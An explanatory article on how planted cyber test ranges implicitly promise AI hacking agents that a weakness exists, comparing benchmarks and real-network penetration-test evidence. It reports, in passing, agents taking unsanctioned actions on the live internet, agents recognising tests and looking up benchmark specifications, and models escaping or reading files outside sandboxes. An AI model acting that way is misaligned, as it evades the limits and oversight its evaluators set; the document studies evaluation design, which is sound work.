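# The existence guarantee in planted cyber test environments and its effect on how AI agents search

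## What planted test networks are and how real networks differ

In tests of AI hacking agents, the existence guarantee is the assurance, stated or implied, that the target has at least one weakness that leads to the objective. It arises because people build the test network and deliberately put weaknesses in it for the agent to find. A real organisation's estate, meaning all the machines, services and accounts it runs, carries no such assurance. It may have one way in, several, or none that anyone could use, and the searcher does not know which at the start. Governments use test networks to judge what AI agents could do to real ones, so it matters whether an agent searches differently when it can count on a weakness being there.

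### What a hacking agent is

A language model by itself only produces text. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes early systems that could reason about an attack but needed a person to run each command and relay the result. In an agent, software called the harness replaces this person. The harness gives the model a task, a set of tools and a budget. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. The loop ends when the agent reaches the objective, the budget runs out, or the model ends the task through whatever means the harness offers.

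The tools can be simple. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models a command line and Python for tasks in which the environment keeps its state between commands. When a run grew too long for the model's context window, the harness replaced the older part with a summary the model had written.

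These agents do penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find security holes before a criminal does. The permission covers only certain systems and actions, known as the scope. He and colleagues divide the work into reconnaissance (learning what is on the network), scanning for weaknesses, exploitation, privilege escalation (turning an ordinary account into a powerful one), lateral movement from machine to machine, and reporting. The client pays for the report, but the contests from which AI testing grew don't include reporting.

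### The contest behind the test

Those contests are called capture the flag. The organisers hide a flag, a secret string, on a vulnerable server, and a player proves they got in by retrieving it. *Modelling web hacking for reinforcement learning* (Erdődi and Zennaro, 2020) defines a challenge as having one exploitable vulnerability, or sometimes a chain of them, and an unambiguous victory condition. In the standard format, every player attacks the same static system. Organisers usually forbid tricking people, such as talking an employee into revealing a password, and try to design challenges that automatic tools and exhaustive guessing cannot solve. Players therefore start out knowing that there is a flaw, that it is technical, and that skill should be enough to reach it. This makes sense in a contest, since few people would enter one in which half the challenges had no solution.

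Erdődi and Zennaro wanted to make hacking a problem that a learning algorithm could practise on, and they were drawn to capture-the-flag contests because these are well defined. Real web hacking, they observe, has vague success conditions and a very wide range of possible moves. They model a challenge as a game with a set of players, a set of actions and a utility function *u* that assigns a value to each outcome. In the simplest version, *u* is positive if the attacker captures the flag and zero otherwise, though they allow for finer gradings. A challenge ends only when the player retrieves the flag or time runs out.

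Under the stark version of the rule, an agent that searches carefully and reports that there is no way in scores zero, the same as an agent that gave up after five minutes. This does no harm in a contest, because the conclusion would always be wrong, but on a target with no way in, the rule would give zero to the only correct answer.

AISI's own testing started from this format. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) recounts that the institute commissioned custom challenges and then adapted public ones. They were easy to grade, since a program only has to check whether the agent's answer matches the hidden string, but Ghanem had many complaints about them. A typical challenge runs on a handful of Linux containers (lightweight, isolated software environments) in a flat network, where each container can see all the others. It rarely contains a serious red herring and seldom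 demands much reconnaissance. Contest players would find reconnaissance dull, but Ghanem suspects that real attacks get stuck at that stage and so wanted to measure it.

### Building a range

AISI responded by moving to cyber ranges, which are contained networks of real or emulated machines for practising or testing attacks and defence. Ranges are much older than AI agents, and Ghanem thinks their largest market is still training people.

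The builders first choose an attack path, the sequence of steps an intruder will take from the starting point to the goal. In *Cyber Ranges for AI*, SpecterOps, a security firm that AISI credits with designing and building ranges for AISI's research, advertises custom scenarios for customers who want to test particular attack paths. The builders then plant weaknesses, which are flaws they put there on purpose or flaws for which they chose the target. For example, they may install an old version of a commercial program and leave it unpatched. According to Ghanem, AISI runs its ranges as virtual machines on its own physical servers so that its engineers can mix operating systems, isolate parts of the network and run unpatched software fairly safely.

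The clues must also fit together. In Ghanem's example, a suspicious-looking PDF in one part of the network leaks information about the architecture of another part. Tools that assemble ranges automatically from a stock of components tend to lose this coherence, which is a reason to design a range by hand. Because someone designed the range, a document found in it is probably there for a purpose.

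Someone should then follow the path from start to finish, because a single service that does not start or a typo in a firewall rule can break a chain of thirty steps. Ghanem describes having people attempt AISI's custom challenges, mainly to learn how hard they are, but anyone who finishes a challenge also shows that it can be solved. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed human experts on over a third of its narrower, self-contained tasks and used experts' estimates of the duration for the rest. An estimate does not prove that anyone can complete the task, although the builders may have other ways of checking. Finally, the builders need a flag or some other prize, and a way to detect that the agent has reached it.

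"The Last Ones" is a range of this type. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimates that a human would need 20 hours. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the objective is to take sensitive data out of a protected internal database. To do this, the agent has to steal credentials, move between machines and do some reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original code. The network is small, and the agent starts with a foothold already inside it. Evaluators score a run by the share of the 32 steps completed, so they can still learn something from an attempt that stalls halfway. During the run, the harness tells the agent only whether it has completed the whole task.

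AISI acknowledges that the range has no active defenders or defensive tools, and that an agent is not penalised for actions that would set off alarms elsewhere. AISI therefore would not conclude that a model able to complete the range could also break into a well-defended system. A year earlier, Ghanem had complained that contests rarely include good defensive monitoring and said ranges should provide it, so the omission was unlikely to be an oversight. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the research organisation RAND also calls for tests with defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but warns that these tests cost considerably more to run.

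All of this criticism concerns defence, which is separate from the existence guarantee. If AISI added a full security team to The Last Ones, the agent would have a harder time, but the path would still be there and the agent could still count on it. A range can also be built without a planted path. AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), "no deliberately planted route to compromise". AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network whose design had gone through threat modelling and a security review, much as a careful company's would.

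### Three promises in one

The existence guarantee has three parts: a weakness exists, the agent can reach it within the scope and with the tools it has, and success will be recognisable. We separate them because a real network can lack any one of them and still have the others.

The Last Ones has a 32-step attack path because its builders made one. A real network may have no usable path, or it may hold only marginal weaknesses, which are real flaws that give an attacker little or nothing towards the objective. A common example is a web server that tells any visitor which software version it runs. Ghanem describes the attack on a corporate network as open-ended exploration, in which the intruder may chain together vulnerabilities "that might not even lead you anywhere". An agent that finds a flaw in a range with one designed path can infer that the flaw is quite likely to be a step along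 it, but that inference is much weaker on a real network.

Estates contain paths that nobody designed, some as intricate as any in a range. AISI describes one in a cloud set-up, where a misconfiguration let an ordinary user reach other users' data through five chained steps. Its engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. In an estate, unlike a range, nobody knows beforehand whether such a path exists.

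Even when a real network can be broken into, a tester may have no permitted way to show it. The only route may run through a supplier's systems that the contract excludes, or it may require a phone call to manipulate help desk staff. Erdődi and Zennaro describe manipulating staff as an ordinary part of real hacking, but contests usually forbid it, and an agent tested at a command line may have no means of doing it.

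A planted test network guarantees that the goal can be reached, but not that a given amount of effort will be enough. AISI gave agents up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) on the test network The Last Ones, and expected scores to keep rising with larger budgets. A failed run may therefore mean that the agent had too little skill or too small a budget, but as long as the network works as its builders intended, there was something to find. When a search of a real network fails, there may have been nothing to find, and neither the agent nor its employer can rule that out from the failure alone.

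People seem to notice the promise of recognition least. A string either matches or it does not, and in the cybersecurity runs that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, including The Last Ones, the agent learned from the harness whether it had succeeded. A tester on a real network gets no such confirmation and has to work out whether a database holds customer records or old test data, or whether a suspicious response amounts to a flaw. Erdődi and Zennaro remark that a human normally has to review what automatic web scanners find. An owner could restore this one promise by putting a marker file in the real database and asking the tester to retrieve it. This would settle what counts as success but would not ensure that a route to the file exists.

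He et al. conclude that contest-style tests tend to overestimate what agents can do in the real world. The existence guarantee is one possible explanation, but so are flat networks and the absence of defenders, and comparing a contest with an organization's real network changes all three at once.

### Targets with nothing to find

A test without the guarantee needs clean targets, which are hosts, services or networks in which the evaluators know of no way to reach the objective. A clean target may still contain a route that a better searcher could find. AISI planted no route in Zero Energy, but the models found attack paths that AISI had not intentionally placed.

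A decoy, such as a file of invented passwords, is made to look exploitable or valuable but does not lead to the objective. Evaluators can put decoys in a network with or without a real path to the objective. A clean target does not have to look exploitable or valuable, and can be an ordinary, well-maintained server. A marginal weakness differs from a decoy because it is a real flaw, usually there by accident.

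A null report is the agent's final statement that it searched and found no usable weakness, with an account of what it checked. That account distinguishes a null report from giving up, because it lets a reader judge how much the search covered. A null report is always wrong on The Last Ones, but on an estate it may be the best work anyone could have done.

A false finding is a reported weakness that does not exist or that nobody could exploit as described. An agent might read a version number, recall a published flaw in that version and report it, unaware that the owner has already applied the fix. In a contest this mistake matters little, because the wrong string fails to match and the player continues. On a real network, somebody has to spend time finding out that the report is wrong. A report of a real weakness is also false if it misstates what an attacker could do with it. For example,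 if a web server reveals more information than it should, reporting that is a true finding, though not a very useful one, but reporting the server as a way into the database is a false one.

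## How an agent learns that a weakness must exist

An agent can rely on the existence guarantee only if something leads it to expect a weakness. Evaluators can plant a flaw without telling the agent, and an agent can expect a flaw where nobody planted one. The expectation can come from the task text, the checker that confirms success, the harness, the layout of the network, signs that the task is an exercise, or the model's training.

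### The task text

An instruction to retrieve a flag, as in AISI's capture-the-flag challenges, implies that a weakness exists, because there would be little point in setting the task if nobody could reach the flag.

Sometimes a single word in the prompt reveals that a weakness exists. In one kind of test in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the agent breaks into an outer machine of a simulated company network and works its way inwards. The prompt lists the entry points and instructs the agent to "identify the exploitable one". The word "the" implies that one of them is exploitable. The paper's example has two entry points, so an agent that rules out one can conclude that the other has a flaw before finding anything wrong with it.

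The prompt for the web tasks is more open-ended. It describes the site as one that "may contain any number of" vulnerabilities, which could include zero. But a later line is an instruction not to stop after one finding, which makes zero seem unlikely. All 15 applications had vulnerabilities, 110 in total.

*VAST* (Wan, 2026), a benchmark built around small web services with business workflows, gives the agent even less assurance that a weakness exists. The system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the task, calls the agent an independent tester and mentions neither a flag nor a flaw. It forbids the agent to claim a result it has not seen in a response, and asks it to finish by stating "what you established and what you could not". An agent could follow these instructions and report that it found no weakness, but it would score nothing, because Wan counts only successful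 attacks and every scenario allows one.

A list of permitted targets is weaker evidence that a weakness exists. According to Chaos Labs' blog post *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the prompt for an AISI range called "Doing Life" specified which networks the agent could attack and which were off limits. Contracts for real penetration tests set the same kinds of limits, whether or not the client's network has a way in.

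### The checker

If an agent can submit a string and get a verdict, that suggests a correct string exists. A rejection rules out only the string submitted. Some benchmarks reveal more by dividing the task into questions with known answers, because each question gives information about what there is to find.

Until the harness on The Last Ones reports success, the agent knows that it has more to do. Unlike a tester on a real network, it never has to consider whether the few minor flaws it has already noted are the only ones.

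Liu and colleagues also tell the agent in advance what will count as proof. For each type of web flaw, the prompt describes a visible effect that the attack must produce, such as reading out a value that the builders placed in the database. In the network tasks, the agent leaves a marker file on each machine it takes over, and a program checks for these files. The agent can therefore recognise success without waiting for a verdict. This kind of checker reveals less about whether a weakness exists, since describing a break-in does not imply that one is possible.

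### The harness

AISI's prompt for the Doing Life tests became public after agents under test took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in July 2026. According to Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the exact prompt is in Appendix B of AISI's technical report. A reader commenting on that post quoted a line from the system prompt, "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work", which went on to recommend that the agent "try different methods and tools".

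The quoted line makes no literal claim about the target, and a client could say the same to a human tester without knowing whether the network had any weaknesses. But it suggests that when an approach fails, the agent should blame the approach, and it doesn't mention that there may have been nothing to find. Combined with an instruction to retrieve a flag, it reads as advice for someone who has not yet found the way in.

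Evaluators have a good reason to write such lines. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions to measure the most they can do. If a capable model stops after its first failed attempt, the score will understate what an attacker could get out of it. On a target with a known path, more persistence can only improve the measurement, though it makes the test more expensive to run.

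Liu and colleagues push agents harder to keep working in their network tasks, giving them a budget of 500 rounds and telling them to "use as much of it as possible". Agents may still end a run early if they believe they have completed the task. These instructions do not clearly cover an agent that has found nothing and thinks there is nothing to find, because it has not completed anything and still has rounds to use.

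A stricter harness could keep prompting for the next command until the agent submits the flag or exhausts the budget. An agent that concluded the target was clean would then be unable to end the run early. In VAST, by contrast, a run ends whenever the model replies without using a tool.

### The layout

The agent can also infer a good deal from what it can reach.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a known bug in real software, and the agent must turn that bug into an attack that runs unauthorised code. The agent connects to a remote target that exposes the vulnerable entry point. If a weakness must exist and only one service is reachable, that service must contain it, even if the prompt never names the service.

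With more services, the agent can reason by elimination. Suppose that exactly one of *n* reachable services has a flaw and that nothing else distinguishes them. Once the agent has correctly ruled out *k* services, each remaining one has a 1/(*n* − *k*) chance of being flawed. With ten services, the chance for the last one rises from 10% at the start to 100% after nine eliminations, so the agent should put all its remaining effort into that service. Without the guarantee, if each service independently has a 10% chance of a flaw, the chance for the last one is still 10% after nine eliminations.

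Builders can weaken this inference by adding hosts that aren't part of any attack chain. In the networks of Liu and colleagues, only 43 of the 156 hosts belong to one. The agent can still assume that a chain exists, but it has to work out which hosts are on it.

Wan gives the agent more information. After logging in, the agent receives a catalogue of the service's routes, parameter names and object identifiers, including those that the attack needs. Wan's rules for the main benchmark forbid routes that nothing links to. An agent that reads the catalogue carefully therefore has a short list of places to look, even though the system prompt does not guarantee that a weakness exists.

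### Signs of an exercise

Test environments are often recognizable as tests because they contain names and descriptions that an agent would be unlikely to find on a company's server. AgentCyberRange's network prompt describes the target as a cyber range, and its marker files have "range1" in their names. In one ExploitGym task, the program that reads out the flag is called "catflag" and sits in a folder named "challenge".

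These signs imply that the target has a weakness only if the agent also assumes that exercises have solutions. That assumption holds for nearly every published contest, but a security drill could use a clean network, where the same file names would mislead the agent.

Agents can recognise a test without such obvious labels. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes agents doing so on BrowseComp, a benchmark for finding obscure information online. After processing about 30 million tokens, they began to recognise that they were in a test and searched for the benchmark's specification. BrowseComp does not involve hacking, but AISI's budgets on The Last Ones run to 100 million tokens, so hacking agents have at least as much opportunity to notice. It is harder to establish whether they do. After the July incident, AISI could not say with certainty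 how far the agents had believed that they were in a fictional scenario.

### Training

A model may learn to expect a weakness during training. Developers train models on tasks that a program can grade, and a hacking task is easiest to grade when someone has shown that it has a solution. Wan designed VAST for both training and testing, and it includes a scenario only if a scripted attack succeeds against it. When filtering the recorded runs for export as training data, Wan dropped 539 unsolved runs, among others. Wan did not train a model on that export in the paper's experiments, but a model trained on it would see only successful searches.

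Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect even if nobody filters the tasks. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat attempts that scored above the average and less likely to repeat those that scored below it. If the target has no weakness and only a flag earns a reward, every attempt scores zero and there is no difference to learn from. A developer could change this by rewarding correct reports that no weakness exists.

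Abdelnabi and colleagues hypothesize that models trained on general knowledge about benchmarks, such as how capture-the-flag challenges are structured, may score higher even on tasks they have never seen. An expectation that every challenge has a solution would be part of such knowledge, but a higher score would not show that this expectation caused the improvement.

### How published tests compare

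The table covers five of the six channels and leaves out training, which depends on the model rather than the test. SpecterOps advertises ranges with "known completion paths", so its customers are guaranteed that a weakness exists, but its public description does not cover what the agent learns.

| Test | Task text | Checker | Persistence and stopping | Layout | Signs of an exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
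| AISI's ranges | Find a flag or protected data | Harness reports completion (The Last Ones) | Prompt urges new methods after a failure (Doing Life) | Several machines; foothold inside the network (The Last Ones) | Fictional target (Doing Life) |
| SpecterOps' ranges | Not described | Not described | Not described | Large networks with defined boundaries | Not described |
| Liu and colleagues: web tasks | "Any number of" flaws; optional hints | Program tests each reported attack | Prompt urges use of the whole budget; early exit possible | One web application | Prompt calls the environment isolated and authorised |
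| Liu and colleagues: network tasks | "The exploitable one"; optional hints | Program looks for marker files | Prompt urges use of the whole budget; early exit possible | 43 of 156 hosts on attack chains | Prompt mentions a cyber range |
| Wang and colleagues | Known bug, with an input that triggers it | Flag, then an AI judge | Early exit possible | Vulnerable entry point exposed | Program named "catflag" |
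| Wan | No flag or flaw mentioned | Program on the server judges the result | Run ends when the model stops using tools | Catalogue lists the relevant routes | Prompt calls the agent a tester |

### Existence, location and description

Knowing that a weakness exists is less useful than knowing where it is. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving agents three levels of hints. In the web tasks, agents received only the site's address, then also the addresses of the vulnerable pages, then also the type of each flaw. The strongest system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex harness, exploited an average of 16.1% of the flaws with no hints. Its score nearly doubled to 32.1% when it knew the pages, but rose only to 33.0% when it also knew the types.

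The results were different on the networks, where the same system completed 31.7% of the tasks with no hints. A map of the network raised this only to 32.5%, but details of the weaknesses raised it to 46.3%. A map shows which machines exist but not which are vulnerable, so it is much less specific than a list of vulnerable pages.

Wan found a starker effect in a service that handed jobs to background components. The weakness was present in every run, but three models failed in all 18 runs when the service did not list the installed components and succeeded in all 18 when it did. An evaluator who saw only the failures might have concluded that the models lacked the skill to exploit the weakness, when they actually lacked the list of components.

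In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues give the agent the source code, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it, but no guarantee that the bug can be exploited. They do not have a working attack for every task, and they acknowledge that some of the bugs may be impossible to exploit. Across all their runs, agents solved 239 of the 898 tasks. Failure on the remaining tasks could mean either that the agents fell short or that there was no solution.

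The agents responded to this uncertainty differently. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging that a bug was not exploitable. In a few other runs, an agent made the same judgement but then looked for a different bug, which makes sense if it still expected that it could get the flag.

### Taking the promise away

An agent may still infer that a weakness exists after an evaluator deletes the sentence "the target contains at least one vulnerability" from the prompt. It may still have a flag to retrieve, a place to submit it, advice not to give up and a single exposed service, any one of which could be enough to convince it. Deleting the flag as well would not remove any expectation of a weakness that the model learned in training.

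An agent may still expect a weakness to exist even when told explicitly that there is none. In some of AISI's Doing Life runs, an error in the prompt led agents to believe that no solution existed within the scope, but the prompt still included a challenge to solve. AISI is now adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, which will make the guarantee more reliable on its ranges.

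An experimenter could measure the effect of the guarantee by giving the same model the same target, tools, budget and means of stopping, and changing only one statement. Half the runs would begin with the assurance that at least one route leads to the objective, and the other half with a warning that there may be none. The experimenter could then compare how long the agents searched, what they tried and what they reported.

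The hint experiments of Liu and colleagues do not isolate the effect of telling an agent that a flaw exists. In the web tasks, the first hint replaces "any number of" flaws with a list of vulnerable pages, so the agent learns that flaws exist and where they are at the same time. In the network tasks, the prompt includes a guarantee of an exploitable entry point at every hint level.

Wan's comparison of prompts is better controlled because it holds the targets and budgets fixed. Three models each attempted 30 tasks under three conditions. They solved 12 of 90 with the basic system prompt, 14 of 90 with a general note on how to read the service's requirements, and 76 of 90 with a detailed guide to the workflow. The guide mentions "the vulnerability mechanism" in passing, which reveals that a vulnerability exists, but its step-by-step instructions are a far more likely reason for the improvement.

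A controlled test of the promise would tell only one of two groups of agents that a weakness exists. If that group searched for longer, the promise would be the natural explanation, since the model's training and the rest of the task would be the same for both groups. If both groups searched for equally long, the result would be ambiguous. The promise might have no effect, or both groups might already have inferred from the flag and the checker that a weakness was there.

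## How often real networks contain a way in

Whether an agent is wrong to expect a weakness in a real network depends on prevalence, the share of targets in a set that have a usable weakness. In a set of planted ranges, prevalence is 100%. Real networks have no single figure, because whether a weakness is usable depends on the objective, the starting point, the scope, and the time and skill available.

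### One firm's tests, several answers

The security firm Rapid7 used to publish statistics on its penetration tests. *Under the Hoodie 2019* covers 180 client jobs between September 2018 and May 2019. The numbers are too old to describe today's networks, but they show how much the answer depends on exactly what is asked.

| Where the testers worked | What they achieved | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|
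| Any network or application | Found at least one vulnerability | 96% |
| From the internet | Reached the internal network | 21% |
| Web application | Took over the whole site | Under 3% |
| Inside the network | Gained administrator control of the domain | 76% |
| Inside the network | Collected sensitive information | 87% |

A domain is the group of computers and accounts that a company manages centrally, so its administrator controls nearly everything. Testers who started inside the network gained that control in about three-quarters of tests, while testers who started from the internet reached the internal network in only about a fifth. In about 88% of the internal tests, the client gave the testers their initial connection to the network.

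How often testers find a way in also depends on what they are allowed to attack. At a medical trials site, Rapid7's testers gained remote access to several computers from the car park by attacking wireless keyboards and mice. A contract that covered only the client's internet addresses would have ruled out this attack, and the site would have looked more secure.

The budget for these tests averaged about 80 hours, but some jobs need far more. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), a study of professional security testers, describes tests of industrial control equipment, which often uses proprietary protocols that testers must first work out. Testers often abandon that work because the contract's time runs out.

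The figures in the table are all success rates, which understate how many networks have a route to the objective if testers sometimes fail to find one. If *p* is the share of networks with a route, and *d* is the chance that testers find a route where there is one, they succeed in a share *p* × *d* of tests. The success rate alone is therefore not enough to work out *p*. A success rate of 21% means that *p* is 21% if testers find a route in every network that has one, 30% if they find one in 70% of those networks, and 42% if they find one in half.

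### Official figures and who gets tested

Governments also test real organisations, but their published figures mostly don't show how often testers find a way in. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) covers 145 assessments in *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024) and labels its percentages "success rates". For initial access, the step of getting into a network, it lists 41.28% for valid accounts and 26.30% for phishing links. But the initial-access percentages add up to 100, which the success rates of separate techniques would have no reason to do. They are more likely shares of the successes, meaning that when testers got in, they used a valid account 41% of the time. If so, the percentages don't show how often testers got in or how often they reached an objective.

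CISA warns in *Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* that its limited sample is not a rigorous statistical picture of the country's organisations. The agency also invites organisations to schedule a test, and those that do may be more careful than average or may already suspect a problem. It is therefore hard to say whether the sample overstates or understates how often real networks contain a way in.

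The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* reports on 13 regulator-led tests of important financial firms. The testers imitate plausible, severe attackers on the firms' live systems. The Bank counts 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. But a tactic is one stage of an attack, such as getting hold of a password, and a team can succeed at many stages without reaching its objective.

The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU* guidance (2025) comes closer to what is needed, because it requires each test report to list "flags reached and not reached", along with the attack paths that worked and those that failed. A flag is an objective the testers agreed on beforehand, so combining many reports would give a success rate for fixed objectives.

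Auditors are a useful source because the organisation under test is not their customer. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) tested ten state systems that run Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Its *Summary Report of Prior Office of Inspector General Penetration Tests* (2025) lists 53 findings from tests between 2020 and 2022. The most common concerned the protection of data in transit, unrepaired software flaws, poor checks on user input and error messages that revealed too much. The auditors judged that the states' controls were generally effective against unsophisticated attacks, and that an attacker would probably need moderate to significant sophistication to compromise the systems. The report does not give the number of systems the testers broke into, and the auditors note that the tests may have missed weaknesses.

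Commercial figures can be much higher. Positive Technologies, another security firm, reports that its testers gained full control of the infrastructure in all 23 of the internal tests in its 2019 dataset. But the dataset includes only projects for clients who agreed to the use of their data, and of those, "only the most informative projects". The firm might well have excluded tests in which its testers made no progress because it considered them uninformative.

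Testing a network also changes how easy it is to break into. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Research Reveals Only 4% of Organizations Protected Their Internal Networks Against Cyberattacks* describes a set of commercial tests in which only one company kept the testers out of its internal network, stopping them in the buffer zone between that network and the internet. The article attributes this to earlier penetration tests and thorough repairs, so the same company might have counted as vulnerable a few years before.

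### AI agents on a live university network

The best evidence on agents in a large network where nobody had planted anything for them to find comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). In the study, AI agents and ten human professionals tested a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 hosts. The university scanned for vulnerabilities every month and set deadlines for repairing them.

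The researchers paid each human $2,000, provided an account with a student's permissions, and asked them to work for at least ten hours. The agents used the same kind of virtual machine as the humans. The researchers had built their own harness, ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises others. When a scan finds something interesting, the supervisor can send another model to investigate while the supervisor continues other work. A separate module checks whether each finding is relevant and reproducible before ARTEMIS submits it.

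The ten humans found 49 distinct, valid vulnerabilities between them, and each found at least one critical flaw that gave system or administrator access. The researchers ran ARTEMIS with two sets of models and counted the first ten hours of each run. Each version submitted 11 reports. Nine of one version's reports were valid (82%), compared with six of the other's (55%). Eight of the humans submitted only valid reports, and the other two had validity rates of 83% and 75%. The better version of ARTEMIS still came second overall on a score that rewarded severe and technically difficult findings.

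One of the false findings shows how an agent can go wrong without a planted trap. The agent tried default passwords on a login page, received the standard code for a successful web request, and reported that it had logged in. The server had rejected the passwords and sent the agent back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once. Such mistakes do more damage where real weaknesses are rarer, because they make up a larger share of what the agent reports.

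The agents and the humans also missed different things. Eight of the ten humans found a serious flaw in a web tool for controlling Windows machines remotely. ARTEMIS looked up the tool's version online, reported some minor misconfigurations in it and moved on. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the humans gave up on because modern browsers wouldn't load its management page. The agents could reach the server because they worked from the command line.

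Lin and colleagues then asked ARTEMIS to look for four specific vulnerabilities that it had missed, with hints ranging from a detailed description to just the name of the host. It found each of them at least once. The researchers conclude that ARTEMIS struggled more to recognise the weaknesses than to exploit them. But the hints also restored the existence guarantee, because they gave the agent a reason to believe that the host was worth searching. With the vaguest hints, it often submitted minor or unexploitable flaws instead of the target.

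The study covers only one network, so it is limited evidence of how common such weaknesses are. It also had no fixed objective, so a participant succeeded by finding anything valid. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so a real intruder might not have got as far.

How common vulnerabilities appear depends heavily on whether one counts networks or hosts. The network as a whole was certainly vulnerable, but if each of the 49 vulnerabilities the human testers found had been on a different host, they would have affected only 0.6% of the hosts. The true share could be higher, since some flaws affected several machines, and most were found by only one or two people, which suggests that an eleventh tester would have found more. Still, as far as anyone knows, an agent that assumed every host had a way in would have been wrong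 about nearly all of them.

### Searching from the inside

AISI has also used models to look for weaknesses in its own systems. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of a staging copy of AISI's research platform. The copy had the same defences as the real platform but no real data. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data, steal credentials or gain wider permissions.

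The team used three methods. In the simplest, a coding agent reviewed the platform's source code. In the second, an autonomous agent probed the running system. In the third, a security researcher worked alongside a model, approving each action and following up the best leads by hand.

Source review produced the most reports of "high" and "critical" weaknesses, and also the most noise. An experienced engineer found that many were less serious than the model had rated them, or impossible to exploit in practice. Some were deliberate compromises by the team, and others had a safeguard elsewhere in the code that the model had not checked. Source review was the easiest method to start, but sorting through its reports took so much expert time that it became the most labour-intensive.

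Both methods that interacted with the running system found the five-step chain described earlier, which let an ordinary user reach other users' data. One model found it using under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens. It probably helped that the probing agent had a concrete objective, which was to read something that a researcher should not be able to read. A reviewer of source code, by contrast, can call a flaw critical without trying to use it.

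AISI's platform had a way in for an attacker who already had a researcher's account. The exercise did not establish whether an outsider could have got in, and one platform is not enough to estimate how common such routes are. But the result is a reason not to assume that a careful organisation's network has no way in just because its own engineers don't know of one.

A similar exercise covered more organisations but less of each. The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly sessions in which teams used models to search government code that was already public. In a month, they produced 407 findings across nine organisations, spending £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. Some were critical and would have let an outsider run code or bypass a login. Others were already known, and other controls compensated for them.

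The teams put a lot of work into filtering their findings. One built a chain of six AI agents, each of which challenged the previous one's conclusions. The chain downgraded one finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A person then checked the results and dealt with the false positives. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre does not report how many candidate findings the teams threw out, or how many collections of code had nothing wrong with them. The total of 407 is therefore weak evidence of how common flaws are. It also covers only code that the teams read, because they did not attack the live services.

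### A search that found nothing

All of these searches found something. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on that model's abilities and risks, describes one that did not. Outside testers gave an early version of the model several cyber tests, some of them in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from the rest of the computer. The model was very good at getting out through known vulnerabilities and misconfigurations. But in a harder test, with a properly configured sandbox and modern patches, it "failed to find any novel exploits".

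This result covers one hardened barrier, which is a much smaller target than an entire network, and its builders can configure it with unusual care. It still shows that a strong model can search a real target and find nothing.

The same testers gave the model a range that simulated an operational technology environment, where computers control physical equipment, and it failed to finish that too. An attacker could reach the range's defined end state through a series of linked exploits, whereas the patched sandbox may have contained nothing to find. Anthropic treats all these results as lower bounds because the model's performance was still improving at the token limit, and a longer search might have changed either outcome.

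Other sandboxes have held up less well. The card also describes an earlier version of Mythos Preview that escaped from a secured computer after a simulated user told it to try. In a later card, Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw Claude Mythos 5.1 use a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment, an incident the company rates as low severity. Either case would contradict the null result only if its sandbox was as well configured and patched as the one in that test. Both are reasons to check which sandbox a model faced before generalizing about sandboxes.

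### Clean to whom?

Whether a search finds a vulnerability also depends on who is searching. Anthropic's security researchers report that Mythos Preview found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Many were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, for 27 years. An expert who examined an OpenBSD machine a few years ago could reasonably have judged it secure, even though the bug was already there.

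An old bug may not give an attacker a way in, because it may only crash the machine or need access that the attacker lacks, and OpenBSD's developers have since patched this one. Still, the discoveries show that "clean" means only "clean as far as these searchers could tell". An evaluator who wants clean targets for a test can record how hard somebody has looked, but cannot prove that a target has no way in.

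Whether a known bug provides a way in depends partly on the attacker's skill. Anthropic gave several models 50 groups of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and asked them to turn one into a working attack. Mythos Preview reliably chose the same two bugs and exploited them. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better when Anthropic removed those two bugs. Based on a few transcripts, the company suspects that Sonnet had also identified them as the best candidates but could not exploit them, and explored the others properly only once they were gone.

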